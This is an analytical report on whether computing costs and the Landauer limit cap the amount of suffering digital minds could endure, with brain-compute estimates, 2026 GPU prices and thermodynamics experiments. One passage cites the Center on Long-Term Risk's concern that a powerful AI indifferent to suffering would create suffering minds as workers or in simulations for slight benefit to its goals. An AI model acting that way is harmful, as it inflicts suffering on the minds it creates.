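# Physical and economic limits on computation as a bound on digital suffering

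## The question and the argument from scarcity

Digital suffering would be suffering in a mind that runs on a computer and has no living body. Nobody has shown that any exists. Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future are still interested in it, because what ended suffering in the past might not end it in a machine. Prisoners die, a population that is starved or worked to death runs out, and the person responsible grows old and is succeeded by someone who may have different aims. If the victim were software, an operator could copy it, restore it from a backup when it broke down, and keep it running for as long as the machine had power.

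Anders Sandberg, who works on brain emulation (copying the working structure of a particular brain into software), made the point about victims in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He said that the ability to run an emulation several times over, stop it, delete it and bring it back "confuses many ethical systems". Holden Karnofsky made a similar point about rulers in *Weak point in “most important century”*, writing that every powerful person so far has had to die, and much changes when power passes to someone else, but digital people need not age. Karnofsky also imagines virtual environments that reset themselves whenever something key in them changes.

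Death would still occur in such a world, and might even become more common. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that many digital minds could have very short lives, since the owner of the hardware would gain by erasing an obsolete mind and loading a better one. The population would not shrink, because a fully grown copy would replace the erased mind at once, whereas a human replacement takes nine months to produce and years to bring up.

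Death and exhaustion may not limit digital suffering, but could cost limit it? A digital mind needs machines, energy to run them, and computing power that could have gone to something else.

### Minds, compute and mind-years

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a computation on a machine. It might be a brain emulation or an AI system that wasn't copied from a human. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* gives an example of the first kind, in which a simulation of a specific person lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual hunger and a virtual inbox just as that person would.

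We assume here, for the sake of argument, that a digital mind could have feelings. Many informed people think this assumption is reasonable. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle and a 50% probability that someone will have created one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already took the idea seriously, so the figures show little more than that some informed people consider it a serious possibility. Some researchers set aside the question of feeling. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller (2026) counts any system with enough outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals, a steady personality and the ability to learn, so his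 totals don't measure how many beings can suffer.

Compute is computing power, or an amount of computation done. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. An exascale supercomputer performs over a quintillion (10^18) calculations each second. A person doing one calculation a second would take more than 30 billion years to do as many, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The promise of exascale computing*. For the human brain, Caviola and Saad report a working figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the supercomputer's rate. Estimates for the brain vary widely, so this figure gives only a sense of scale.

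A mind-year is one year as experienced by one human-like mind, however long it takes by the clock. The distinction matters because a digital mind could run much faster than a human one. Shulman and Bostrom think that thousands of times human speed is likely, given enough hardware, and perhaps millions. They argue that subjective time is then the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life, and the same must be true of how much someone suffers. In *Enhanced punishment*, a 2013 blog post, the philosopher Rebecca Roache described, without advocating it, a punishment in which a convict's uploaded mind would run a million times faster than normal and serve a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours. The convict would experience 1,000 mind-years in that time, the same total as a thousand minds running at ordinary speed for one calendar year.

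Running a mind faster takes less time but the same amount of computation. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s at normal speed, a mind-year takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A thousand mind-years take a thousand times as much, whether they run over a millennium or a working day, though the working day requires far more hardware at once. The mind-year is therefore the right unit for estimating cost. When Roache says that the uploaded sentence would be much cheaper for the taxpayer, she is comparing it with keeping a living prisoner alive for a thousand years.

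The last term is s-risk, short for suffering risk. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines it as the risk of an outcome that brings severe suffering in an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks, instead requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that also holds 10^35 happy ones, a ratio of one to ten billion. Sotala and Gloor's threshold suits the present question better, since past suffering is at least a fixed quantity to measure against.

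### The argument, step by step

A reader of Roache's post put the argument from scarcity in miniature, in the comments. If the means of extending life were scarce, or even just limited and in demand, a society would be unlikely to spend them on punishing people. Applied to digital minds and written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Every mind-year uses at least some minimum of resources.
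2. The resources that anyone can reach are finite.
3. Those who control the resources have other uses for them, which they value.
4. So the total amount of digital suffering is finite.
5. So the total will be small, or there will be none.

Step 4 relies only on the finite resources and the minimum amount of them that a mind-year uses. If the reachable resources are R and a mind-year uses at least c, nobody can ever run more than R/c mind-years, which is finite if R is finite and c is above zero.

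The argument requires a fixed minimum, above zero, on the resources each mind-year uses. Suppose engineers kept improving their machines, so that the first mind-year used one unit of energy, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Every mind-year would use some energy, but two units would be enough to run an unlimited number of them.

Step 4 also makes a small unstated assumption that one mind-year can contain only a limited amount of suffering. This seems safe for human-like minds, but Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility of engineered minds with bliss or misery outside the human range, and the argument would need some other limit for these. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions that resources might not be finite if a system pursuing its goals could create new universes, in the unlikely event that physics allows it. Apart from these reservations, step 4 seems sound.

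Step 5 is far weaker. Suppose that a fraction f of all resources goes to minds that suffer. The number of suffering mind-years can then be as high as f × R/c. People have other uses for their resources, so f is less than one and may well be low. But if R/c is 10^25, a fraction of one in a trillion still supports ten trillion mind-years of suffering. Getting from "other uses" to "small or none" requires showing that f is low enough to cancel out whatever R/c turns out to be, and the premises don't show that.

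The premise about other uses is also doubtful. Some people value punishment and will pay for it. Roache made this point in reply to the reader, noting that prisons already run on limited public money, so spending a limited resource on punishment would differ from present practice only in degree, if at all. Someone who gives up cruelty to put the resource to other uses may also cause suffering through those uses. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that a powerful AI system with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit" to its goals, for instance as workers or inside scientific simulations.

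Scarcity can also limit the number of digital minds too late. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which owners keep making digital minds until a mind's wages only just cover its running costs, with natural resources as the limiting factor. Resources do limit the population in this economy, but only once it is as large as they can support and the minds in it are living at subsistence.

Still, the premise has some support. Shiller reasons that digital minds are worth building only where their value outweighs the resources they use, and he allows that the price of computing may limit some of the more indulgent uses. Those would presumably include cruelty for its own sake. Yet he also concludes that computation costs "do not appear to be a hard limit" on numbers over the next few decades, and that demand will matter more. In one of his moderate projections, a ten-thousandth of the capacity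 of AI chips supports about 530 million digital minds in 2035, more than the population of the United States. He bases the computation each mind needs on a small language model, Llama-2 7B, so the same capacity would support fewer minds if each needed more.

### Finite, no worse than the past, or not worthwhile

People who appeal to scarcity may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. They may mean that digital suffering would be finite, that it would be no larger than the suffering of the past, or that causing it would not be worth anyone's while.

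The claim about finitude does not support the claim about scale, because a finite total can still be many times larger than all the suffering in history. The claim about motive does not settle the scale either. Natural selection has produced enormous suffering among wild animals without anyone finding it worthwhile, while a rich sadist might think the expense justified and still cause less suffering than a single medieval plague. The three claims also depend on different evidence. Physics and cosmology bear on whether the total is finite. Comparing the total with the past requires estimates of future computing and of how much suffering there has been. The question of motive belongs mainly to economics and psychology, though the history of prisons is also relevant.

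Of the three, finitude is the easiest to defend and offers the least comfort.

The opposing view is that a limit can be real and still far too high to protect anyone. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. They argue that if even a small fraction of those lives were hellish, the suffering would be vastly greater than all that Earth has seen. One in a trillion of the minds around a single star would be ten trillion sufferers, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion by considering energy. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run many orders of magnitude more computation than biology does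 now. Karnofsky thinks that digital people could go for billions of years without running low on resources, though he concedes that his case for such long stability is thin.

The opposing view establishes that there could be enough computation for a catastrophe, but not that anybody would use it that way. The "small fraction" in Sotala and Gloor's argument is an assumption, not an estimate. The view also fits the distant future better than the near one. Some of the experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad thought that computing for a trillion digital minds, which would take about 10^27 FLOP/s on the working figure for the brain, might have to wait for space travel, or that energy would run short around 2030 on the present course. Others thought there might be enough effective computing power on the day the first digital mind appears. Scarcity could limit the number of digital minds for some decades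 but not after that.

The report first considers whether a mind-year has a minimum price and how low that price might be. The answer depends on what one mind costs to run, the least energy a computation must use, and reversible computing, which in principle wastes very little energy. The report then tests the step from "finite" to "small" by considering how small a share of future computing would produce more suffering than all of the past. Next it covers whether anyone could run a mind forever, which bears on the premise of finite resources, and whether more computation would bring more suffering at all, which is a weak point in the opposing view. The last and longest part covers the premise about other uses. It considers opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative one gives up) as a reason not to pay for pointless suffering, the suffering that serves somebody's purpose, and the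 record of labour camps and prisons, whose keepers also had other uses for their money.

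## What it costs to run one mind

The argument from scarcity begins with the claim that every mind-year uses some minimum of resources. The cost of a mind-year today would depend on the price of chips and electricity, and on how much of a brain's activity a machine would have to reproduce. Most of the uncertainty is about the brain, because published estimates of a human brain's compute range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s, while buyers know the price of a chip to within a factor of two or so.

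### Counting synapses and firing rates

A human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The most common way to estimate the brain's compute is to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive at each one and by the number of operations needed to model one arrival.

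Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which estimates the brain's computation from the number of spikes reaching its synapses each second. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, well below the 10 or 100 that many earlier writers assumed, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one addition, because it just moves the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by the strength of the synapse. A real synapse's effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds,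 and Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per arrival to cover this and other complications. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The models that need the least computation use about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain, which is still within the range.

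Another approach starts with a part of the nervous system whose function engineers can already replicate. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could match the retina with a billion calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and because some recent neural-network models of retinal cells need 10^7 FLOP/s or more for a single cell.

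Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. The upper figure is based partly on the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release, which limits how many bits the brain can erase on 20 watts.

These estimates cover the computation needed to perform the tasks a brain can perform, and Carlsmith deliberately leaves consciousness out. A machine that matched a person at every task might feel nothing. The 10^15 figure is also not a minimum. Carlsmith compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build it but not the fewest that would work.

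### Emulating the brain in finer detail

To be reasonably sure of copying whatever in a particular brain feels, we may have to simulate the brain in much more detail than matching its performance on tasks would require. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a Future of Humanity Institute roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimates the computing power needed at several levels of detail. A model that lumps neurons into populations needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and one that tracks each neuron's spikes needs 10^18. Dividing every neuron into thousands of small compartments, each with its own electrical state, takes 10^22. Adding the cell's chemistry raises the figure to 10^25, and tracking single molecules raises it to 10^43.

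In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most people thought the right level lay between individual spikes and cell chemistry, so between 10^18 and 10^25. Carlsmith suspects the invitees were not a neutral sample. He also points out that the roadmap's own inputs for the spiking model multiply to 10^19, not 10^18.

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", again because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. They use two reference models, one with the simplest spiking neurons and one with five compartments per neuron and synapses that weaken with use and recover. Neither model includes the lasting synaptic changes that form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that running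 the five-compartment model in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Nearly all of that computation is for synapses, most of which are idle at any moment, so a program that computed only the active ones could reduce the total to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. The detailed calculations are rough, and the AI model Claude did much of the work. But Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, reaches a similar estimate of 1 to 10 million operations per second for each neuron with its synapses, or about 10^17 to 10^18 for 86 billion neurons.

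In 2024 Lu and colleagues ran a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that also run most AI. The model ran 120 times slower than a living brain, which Schons attributes to the connections between the chips. In late 2025 a team showed that a spiking network could be scaled to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on the German supercomputer JUPITER, which Futurism describes as matching the human cerebral cortex. A more detailed model on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer simulates a mouse's cortex, with about ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*.

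None of these is a copy of a particular person. They are evidence that machines of roughly the right size exist, but they tell us hardly anything about what a mind needs. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away. Scanning a brain would cost perhaps $4 billion with an optimised version of present methods, according to the LessWrong post, but the owner of the scan would pay that only once, however many copies ran.

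### Memory

A FLOP/s figure covers only the arithmetic. The machine must also store the state of every synapse in memory the processors can reach quickly, and for a brain that memory can cost more than the arithmetic.

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the strengths of the synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program regenerated the wiring whenever it was needed. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom note that this method is ill suited to emulation. A particular person's wiring has to come from a scan, so a program cannot generate it as needed.

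Their memory estimates are 50 terabytes for the population model, 8,000 for the spiking-neuron model and 10,000 for the compartment model. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s. One H100 could in principle do all of the population model's arithmetic, but holding the model in memory would take 625. The spiking-neuron model would need 1,000 H100s for its arithmetic and 100,000 for its memory. Only the compartment model would need more chips for arithmetic than for memory.

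Copies of a mind can share some of the resources needed to run it. In the comments on *Brain efficiency*, another LessWrong post, its author estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run about 1,000 instances of a single brain-sized artificial network, at roughly a kilowatt each. The chips store the network's connections once, and each instance adds only its own activity. The same should hold for emulations as long as their synapses don't change, so a thousand copies of one mind that never learns would take far fewer resources to run than a thousand different people. Once the copies begin to learn, each needs its own set of connections, and the saving shrinks.

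### A mind-year at 2026 prices

If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 is enough to run it, setting memory requirements aside for now and assuming the software keeps the chip fully busy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour, so running one mind for a year (8,766 hours) would cost about $17,500 in rent. That is less than many rich countries spend on holding one prisoner for a year.

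Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts, and its share of the server and cooling brings the total to roughly 1 kilowatt. Over a year, that is 8,766 kilowatt-hours, or 3.2 × 10^10 joules. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $880, which is 5% of the rent. If an owner paid an assumed $30,000 for the chip and used it for five years, the hardware would cost $6,000 a year, and electricity would be about 13% of the combined cost.

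Every item grows in step with the compute, so the larger cases follow directly:

| Compute needed | H100 chips | Power | Energy per mind-year | Electricity bill | Rent per mind-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 1 kW | 3.2 × 10^10 J | $880 | $17,500 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.2 × 10^13 J | $880,000 | $17.5 million |
| 10^22 FLOP/s | 10 million | 10 GW | 3.2 × 10^17 J | $8.8 billion | $175 billion |

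If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware to run it costs about as much as a cheap car. If it needs 10^22 FLOP/s, running it would take the output of ten large nuclear reactors and a quarter of the world's H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which the post's forecast puts at 40 million. Nobody could run many such minds on present hardware.

A brain uses about 20 watts, or 6.3 × 10^8 joules a year, which is less than $20 worth of electricity. The single chip in the cheapest case uses 50 times as much power, and the thousand chips in the middle case use 50,000 times as much.

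The estimates in all three rows are too low for an emulation. The H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only with circuits built for the large matrix multiplications of AI, which, according to the post, a brain simulation cannot use. Without them the chip manages 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s at standard precision, so even the cheapest case needs 15 chips and costs about $260,000 a year. Memory requirements raise the cost further, while skipping idle synapses lowers it. With all of this included, the post's estimate is about 20,000 chips for one emulation, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000. That costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million per mind-year. A mind-year on the slow 2024 simulation would have cost about $29 billion, because it would have taken 120 calendar years on 14,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each.

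Speed is also limited. An emulation of this kind updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. The post puts the maximum at about five times human speed. At a hundred times, each step would have to fit into a microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and return. An emulation on present hardware therefore could not serve Roache's thousand-year sentence in a working day, even if the operator could pay for it, though the operator could still run a thousand copies for a year each.

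### How fast the price is falling

Two supercomputers give a rough measure of the recent trend. Fugaku, from 2020, delivers about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith puts its cost at around $1 billion. El Capitan, from 2024, delivers 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a machine of that class. Computing power per dollar rose about sevenfold in four years, though this exaggerates the improvement because Fugaku's budget also paid for developing its technology. Both machines draw roughly 30 megawatts, so FLOP per joule rose about fourfold.

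At $2 an hour, a dollar now rents at most 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP on an H100. If that amount rose sevenfold every four years, the mind-year that now costs $17,500 would cost $2,500 after four years and about $360 after eight. Rental prices depend on demand as well as technology, so they could easily fall more slowly.

On the same assumptions, energy would rise from 5% of the bill now to about 9% in four years and nearly half in sixteen, because energy efficiency has improved more slowly than the price of computation has fallen. The minimum energy a computation can use would therefore matter a good deal to later buyers, though it matters little to anyone paying for a mind-year in 2026.

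Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years the peak FLOP/s of chips has tripled, while the rate at which they read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between them 1.4-fold. El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. Memory and the links between chips currently limit emulations, so the price of emulations will probably fall more slowly than that of computing in general.

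Forecasts of computing prices have a mixed record. Sandberg and Bostrom's optimistic trend implied that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 10^18 FLOP/s needed for a spiking emulation. Reaching that speed would still take about a thousand H100s, which cost $30 million at $30,000 each. Their cautious trend, in which computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, gave a date of 2042, which looks attainable.

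They also observed that a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing needs moves the date of an affordable emulation by only about five years. The same reasoning applies to when cruelty becomes affordable. If a mind turns out to need 10^22 FLOP/s rather than 10^15, its price on the cautious trend would fall to today's $17,500 in about 45 years. High costs would therefore protect digital people for decades, and for longer only if progress in computing stalled.

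### Smaller minds, simulated bodies and doubts about hardware

These figures may be too high, because a mind may need much less computation than a brain does. Brains evolved under tight physical constraints, and much of what they do has nothing to do with thought. Suffering may need even less computation. Many people believe that mice suffer, and a mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human. If cost is proportional to the number of synapses, emulating a mouse would cost a thousandth as much as emulating a human at the same level of detail, or $17.50 a year in the cheapest case.

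Even a human emulation might be simplified. The reference models that cannot form lasting memories are easier to build, and according to the LessWrong post, one might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It would be useless as a colleague, but might be enough for someone who meant to reset the victim every few minutes, if such a limited emulation can feel at all.

Developers might also train a smaller network to imitate an emulation. The gap between Carlsmith's 10^15 and the compute of a detailed emulation suggests that this could take far less compute to run. But a network that has learned to produce a person's responses may lack whatever allowed the original to feel. The post also warns that generating the training data could mean putting an emulated person through years of experience, which might involve a good deal of suffering.

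Simulating a body and its surroundings, by contrast, increases the computation needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10^14 FLOP/s for a complete body with about 600 muscles, and several times that for an environment convincing to all the senses, mostly for vision. Together these could add about 50% to the computation for a mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but would be negligible for one that needs 10^18.

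But a tormentor could skip most of the simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom think that convincing surroundings might be necessary only for the emulated person's long-term mental well-being. A merely adequate world, like those in video games by 2008, would probably feel confining and lacking in sensation. Pain is among the simplest senses to simulate, because the program only has to activate the pain receptors. A miserable mind's body and surroundings would therefore take less computation than a contented one's.

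A deeper objection is that ordinary digital hardware, such as a rack of H100s, cannot feel, so no amount of spending on it would produce suffering. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind does not create one, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anything wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, such as the neuroscientist Christof Koch, hold that consciousness depends on a machine's physical cause-and-effect structure, and that a conventional computer has almost none of the required structure, however good its program.

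Neither view rules out feeling in every machine. Searle accepted that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and Koch allows that hardware wired like a brain might be conscious. Engineers already build chips with physical circuits that act as neurons and synapses. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take nearly 800 of these systems to reach 10^14 synapses, the low end of the human range. They would be expensive, but at Intel's stated maximum of 2,600 watts each, they would draw only about 2 megawatts in total, far less than the largest GPU clusters that AI companies run today.

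## The least energy a computation must use

Later chips will use less energy than an H100, but there may be a fixed minimum for ordinary chips. The argument from scarcity requires such a minimum, and the best candidate is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961.

### From two possible states to one

A one-bit memory can be modelled as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The particle represents 0 when it is in the left well and 1 when it is in the right. Erasing the memory means putting the particle in the left well, wherever it was before. Computers constantly lose information in this way, even when they aren't clearing memory. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and outputs one. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10.

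Erasure releases heat because it reduces entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Before the erasure the particle could be in either well, and afterwards it can only be in one, so W halves and the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

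At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 K, close to the present temperature of deep space, it is a hundredth of that, 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. Refrigerating a computer to 3 K on Earth would not save energy overall, because pumping heat from 3 K up to 300 K takes at least 99 times as much energy as the heat removed. The lower temperature saves energy only where the surroundings are also cold, which matters for whether a mind could be run forever.

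An operator cannot avoid the heat of erasure by looking at the particle first and moving it only if it is on the right. In letters to the journal Inference (2019), the physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan explain that whoever looked now has a record of where the particle was, so the bit has not been erased, only moved to another memory. A true reset uses the same procedure whatever the memory holds. In theirs, the operator lowers the barrier until the particle wanders between the wells, pushes it slowly to the left, raises the barrier again and stops pushing. The slow push takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which ends up as heat. For a memory with N wells, the work is kT ln N.

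Landauer's formula covers only the case of two equally likely states and one surrounding temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the general rule that the minimum energy is kT times the fall in entropy, measured in natural units. The minimum for erasing a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten is therefore less than half the minimum for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

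### Experiments on single bits

For half a century nobody could measure such small amounts of heat. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues did so in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), using a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser switching between two points 10,000 times a second created two wells, and the bead stored one bit by sitting in one or the other. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, and then moved the water so that its drag carried the bead into the right-hand well. They then restored the barrier and calculated the heat from a recording of the bead's path.

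The average heat released, measured over more than 600 cycles, fell as the erasure was slowed and levelled off at kT ln 2. Single runs sometimes released less because the random motion of the water molecules pushed the bead the right way, but the average did not go below the limit. The procedure worked at most about 95% of the time, and an unreliable erasure has a lower minimum. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the minimum is 0.37 kT, about half of kT ln 2.

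Other groups have since tested the limit with electrical circuits, nanomagnets, trapped ions and tiny vibrating strips, according to *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, 2026). Dago and Bellon erased a bit using only 78% of the limit on average. They stored the bit in a vibrating strip, and an electronic controller created the two wells by switching a voltage whenever the strip crossed the middle. When they made the controller switch slightly late, it drew energy out of the strip and in effect cooled it.

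They do not regard this as a violation. To switch late, the controller has to store which side the strip came from, and their measurement leaves out the energy needed to erase that record. In an extreme version of the experiment, the measured work would be zero and the unmeasured energy would be exactly kT ln 2.

### Norton's objections

Tests of particular devices cannot show that every possible device obeys the limit. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that the usual derivations don't show it either. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) and *Too Good to be True* (2025), Norton objects to the claim that erasure reduces the memory's entropy. A particle that stores a bit must stay in one well to work as a memory. Our not knowing which well it is in does not make it wander between them as a gas molecule wanders around a box. On this view, a memory with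 unknown contents has the same thermodynamic entropy as a blank one. Norton accepts that entropy rises when the operator lowers the barrier and lets the particle wander, but sees no proof that every method of erasure must include that step.

In *Landauer Defended*, Ladyman and Robertson (2013) reply with a proof by contradiction that Ladyman and colleagues first published in 2007. If a machine could erase bits with less heat than the limit, someone could connect it to a box holding a single gas molecule and run the two in a cycle whose only effect was to turn heat into work, which would break the second law. Norton answered that the steps in the proof could be combined to break the second law even without such a machine. Ladyman and Robertson respond that Norton's combination relies on a device that reads its own state and changes itself accordingly, so that one bit both controls the change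 and undergoes it. They argue that no physical process can work like that, though they concede that Norton was right that there was no general proof before 2007.

If the proof is sound, the limit is as secure as the second law, which is about as secure as anything in physics. Norton sees this as a reason to think the principle adds nothing new to thermodynamics. Even if he is right, the argument from scarcity only requires that a minimum exists.

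Norton also argues that the true minimum is higher. At the scale of molecules, random thermal motion can push any process backwards, and making it likely to finish creates entropy whether or not it erases anything, so Norton thinks every step must use some energy. Norton's web page *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation* gives an example in which completing a step with odds of 20 to 1 in favour takes 3 kT, more than four times the Landauer limit. Other derivations ignore these fluctuations, but Myrvold's *Shakin' All Over* (2020) offers a proof of Landauer's principle that takes them into account. Myrvold and Norton describe their two analyses as compatible in a joint note.

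### The price of speed

The limit applies to an infinitely slow erasure, and a faster one releases more heat. Bérut and colleagues found that the excess heat is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken, as theory predicts, and *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), a longer account of the experiment, reports the same pattern. In *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025), Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues were the first to reach the theoretical minimum for an erasure of a given duration. They also held a bead in laser light, but shaped the wells so that every part of the bead's probability distribution moved at a steady speed to its final position. The erasure succeeded 98% of the time. Faster or more accurate erasure required more work.

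The excess over the limit can be small. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration*, used a strip that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. When they erased slowly with a simple procedure, the excess was about 4.2 kT divided by the number of vibrations during the erasure. An erasure lasting 100 vibrations, about a tenth of a second, would use only 6% more energy than the limit. A device that settles faster could reach the same efficiency in less time.

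When the erasure takes less than about two vibrations, the strip has no time to pass its heat to the air. It warms up, and the minimum work rises 44%, from kT ln 2 to kT, before further losses. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to find better procedures for this range, and with these the work grew much more slowly with speed than with the simple procedure.

In *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (2026), Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues write that reaching the limit exactly would take unlimited time, energy or complexity. They calculate that ordinary bits have an advantage over quantum ones here, because an ordinary bit consists of many parts, such as the electrons in a memory cell, and a machine can act on all of them at once. Adding parts makes the erasure more reliable without making it slower.

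### What keeps chips above the limit

Chips release far more heat than speed alone would explain, mainly because they have to keep their signals clear of thermal noise. The chance that noise supplies an energy E falls off as e^(-E/kT), so keeping errors from noise down to one in 10^15 takes an energy barrier of about 35 kT, fifty times the Landauer limit. Conventional chips turn that energy into heat each time they change a bit because they let the electric charge drain away, though physics does not require this. In a presentation, Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratories puts the minimum energy for the smallest possible transistor gate at about 2 electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10^-19 joules (Frank 2020).

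A working circuit needs much more energy per bit than the smallest possible gate. Fast transistors are 10 to 20 times the minimum width, each signal usually drives several of them, and the wires hold charge too. Frank calculates that such factors multiply the energy by about 500, to roughly 1,000 electronvolts per bit. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) reports a similar figure from the industry's roadmap. In that roadmap, the energy of a typical signal levels off around 2030 at 2 × 10^-16 joules, which is 70,000 times the Landauer limit.

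Frank and Edwards estimated in 2023 that conventional chips were within about a factor of ten of their ultimate efficiency. The roadmap projected a twofold improvement by 2037, and perhaps another fourfold would be possible before thermal noise became a problem. At that pace, chips made in 2025 and 2026 would still use four to ten times the practical minimum energy. Some engineers hope to avoid this limit by using noise instead of suppressing it. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) describes one such chip, first tested in August 2025 by the startup Normal Computing. The company is aiming for a thousandfold gain in efficiency, but nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale.

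Bérut and colleagues estimate that computers use 1,000 times the Landauer limit, Wolpert puts the gap at seven or eight orders of magnitude, and Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put it at a factor of a billion. These estimates probably differ largely because they count different things. Switching the smallest gate in Frontier, a supercomputer from 2022, takes about 5 × 10^-18 joules, or 1,700 times the limit. A whole 8-bit operation on an H100 takes 1.8 × 10^-13 joules at the chip's peak rate, or 60 million times the limit. If the server and cooling are included, at a kilowatt for 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP takes 350 million times the limit.

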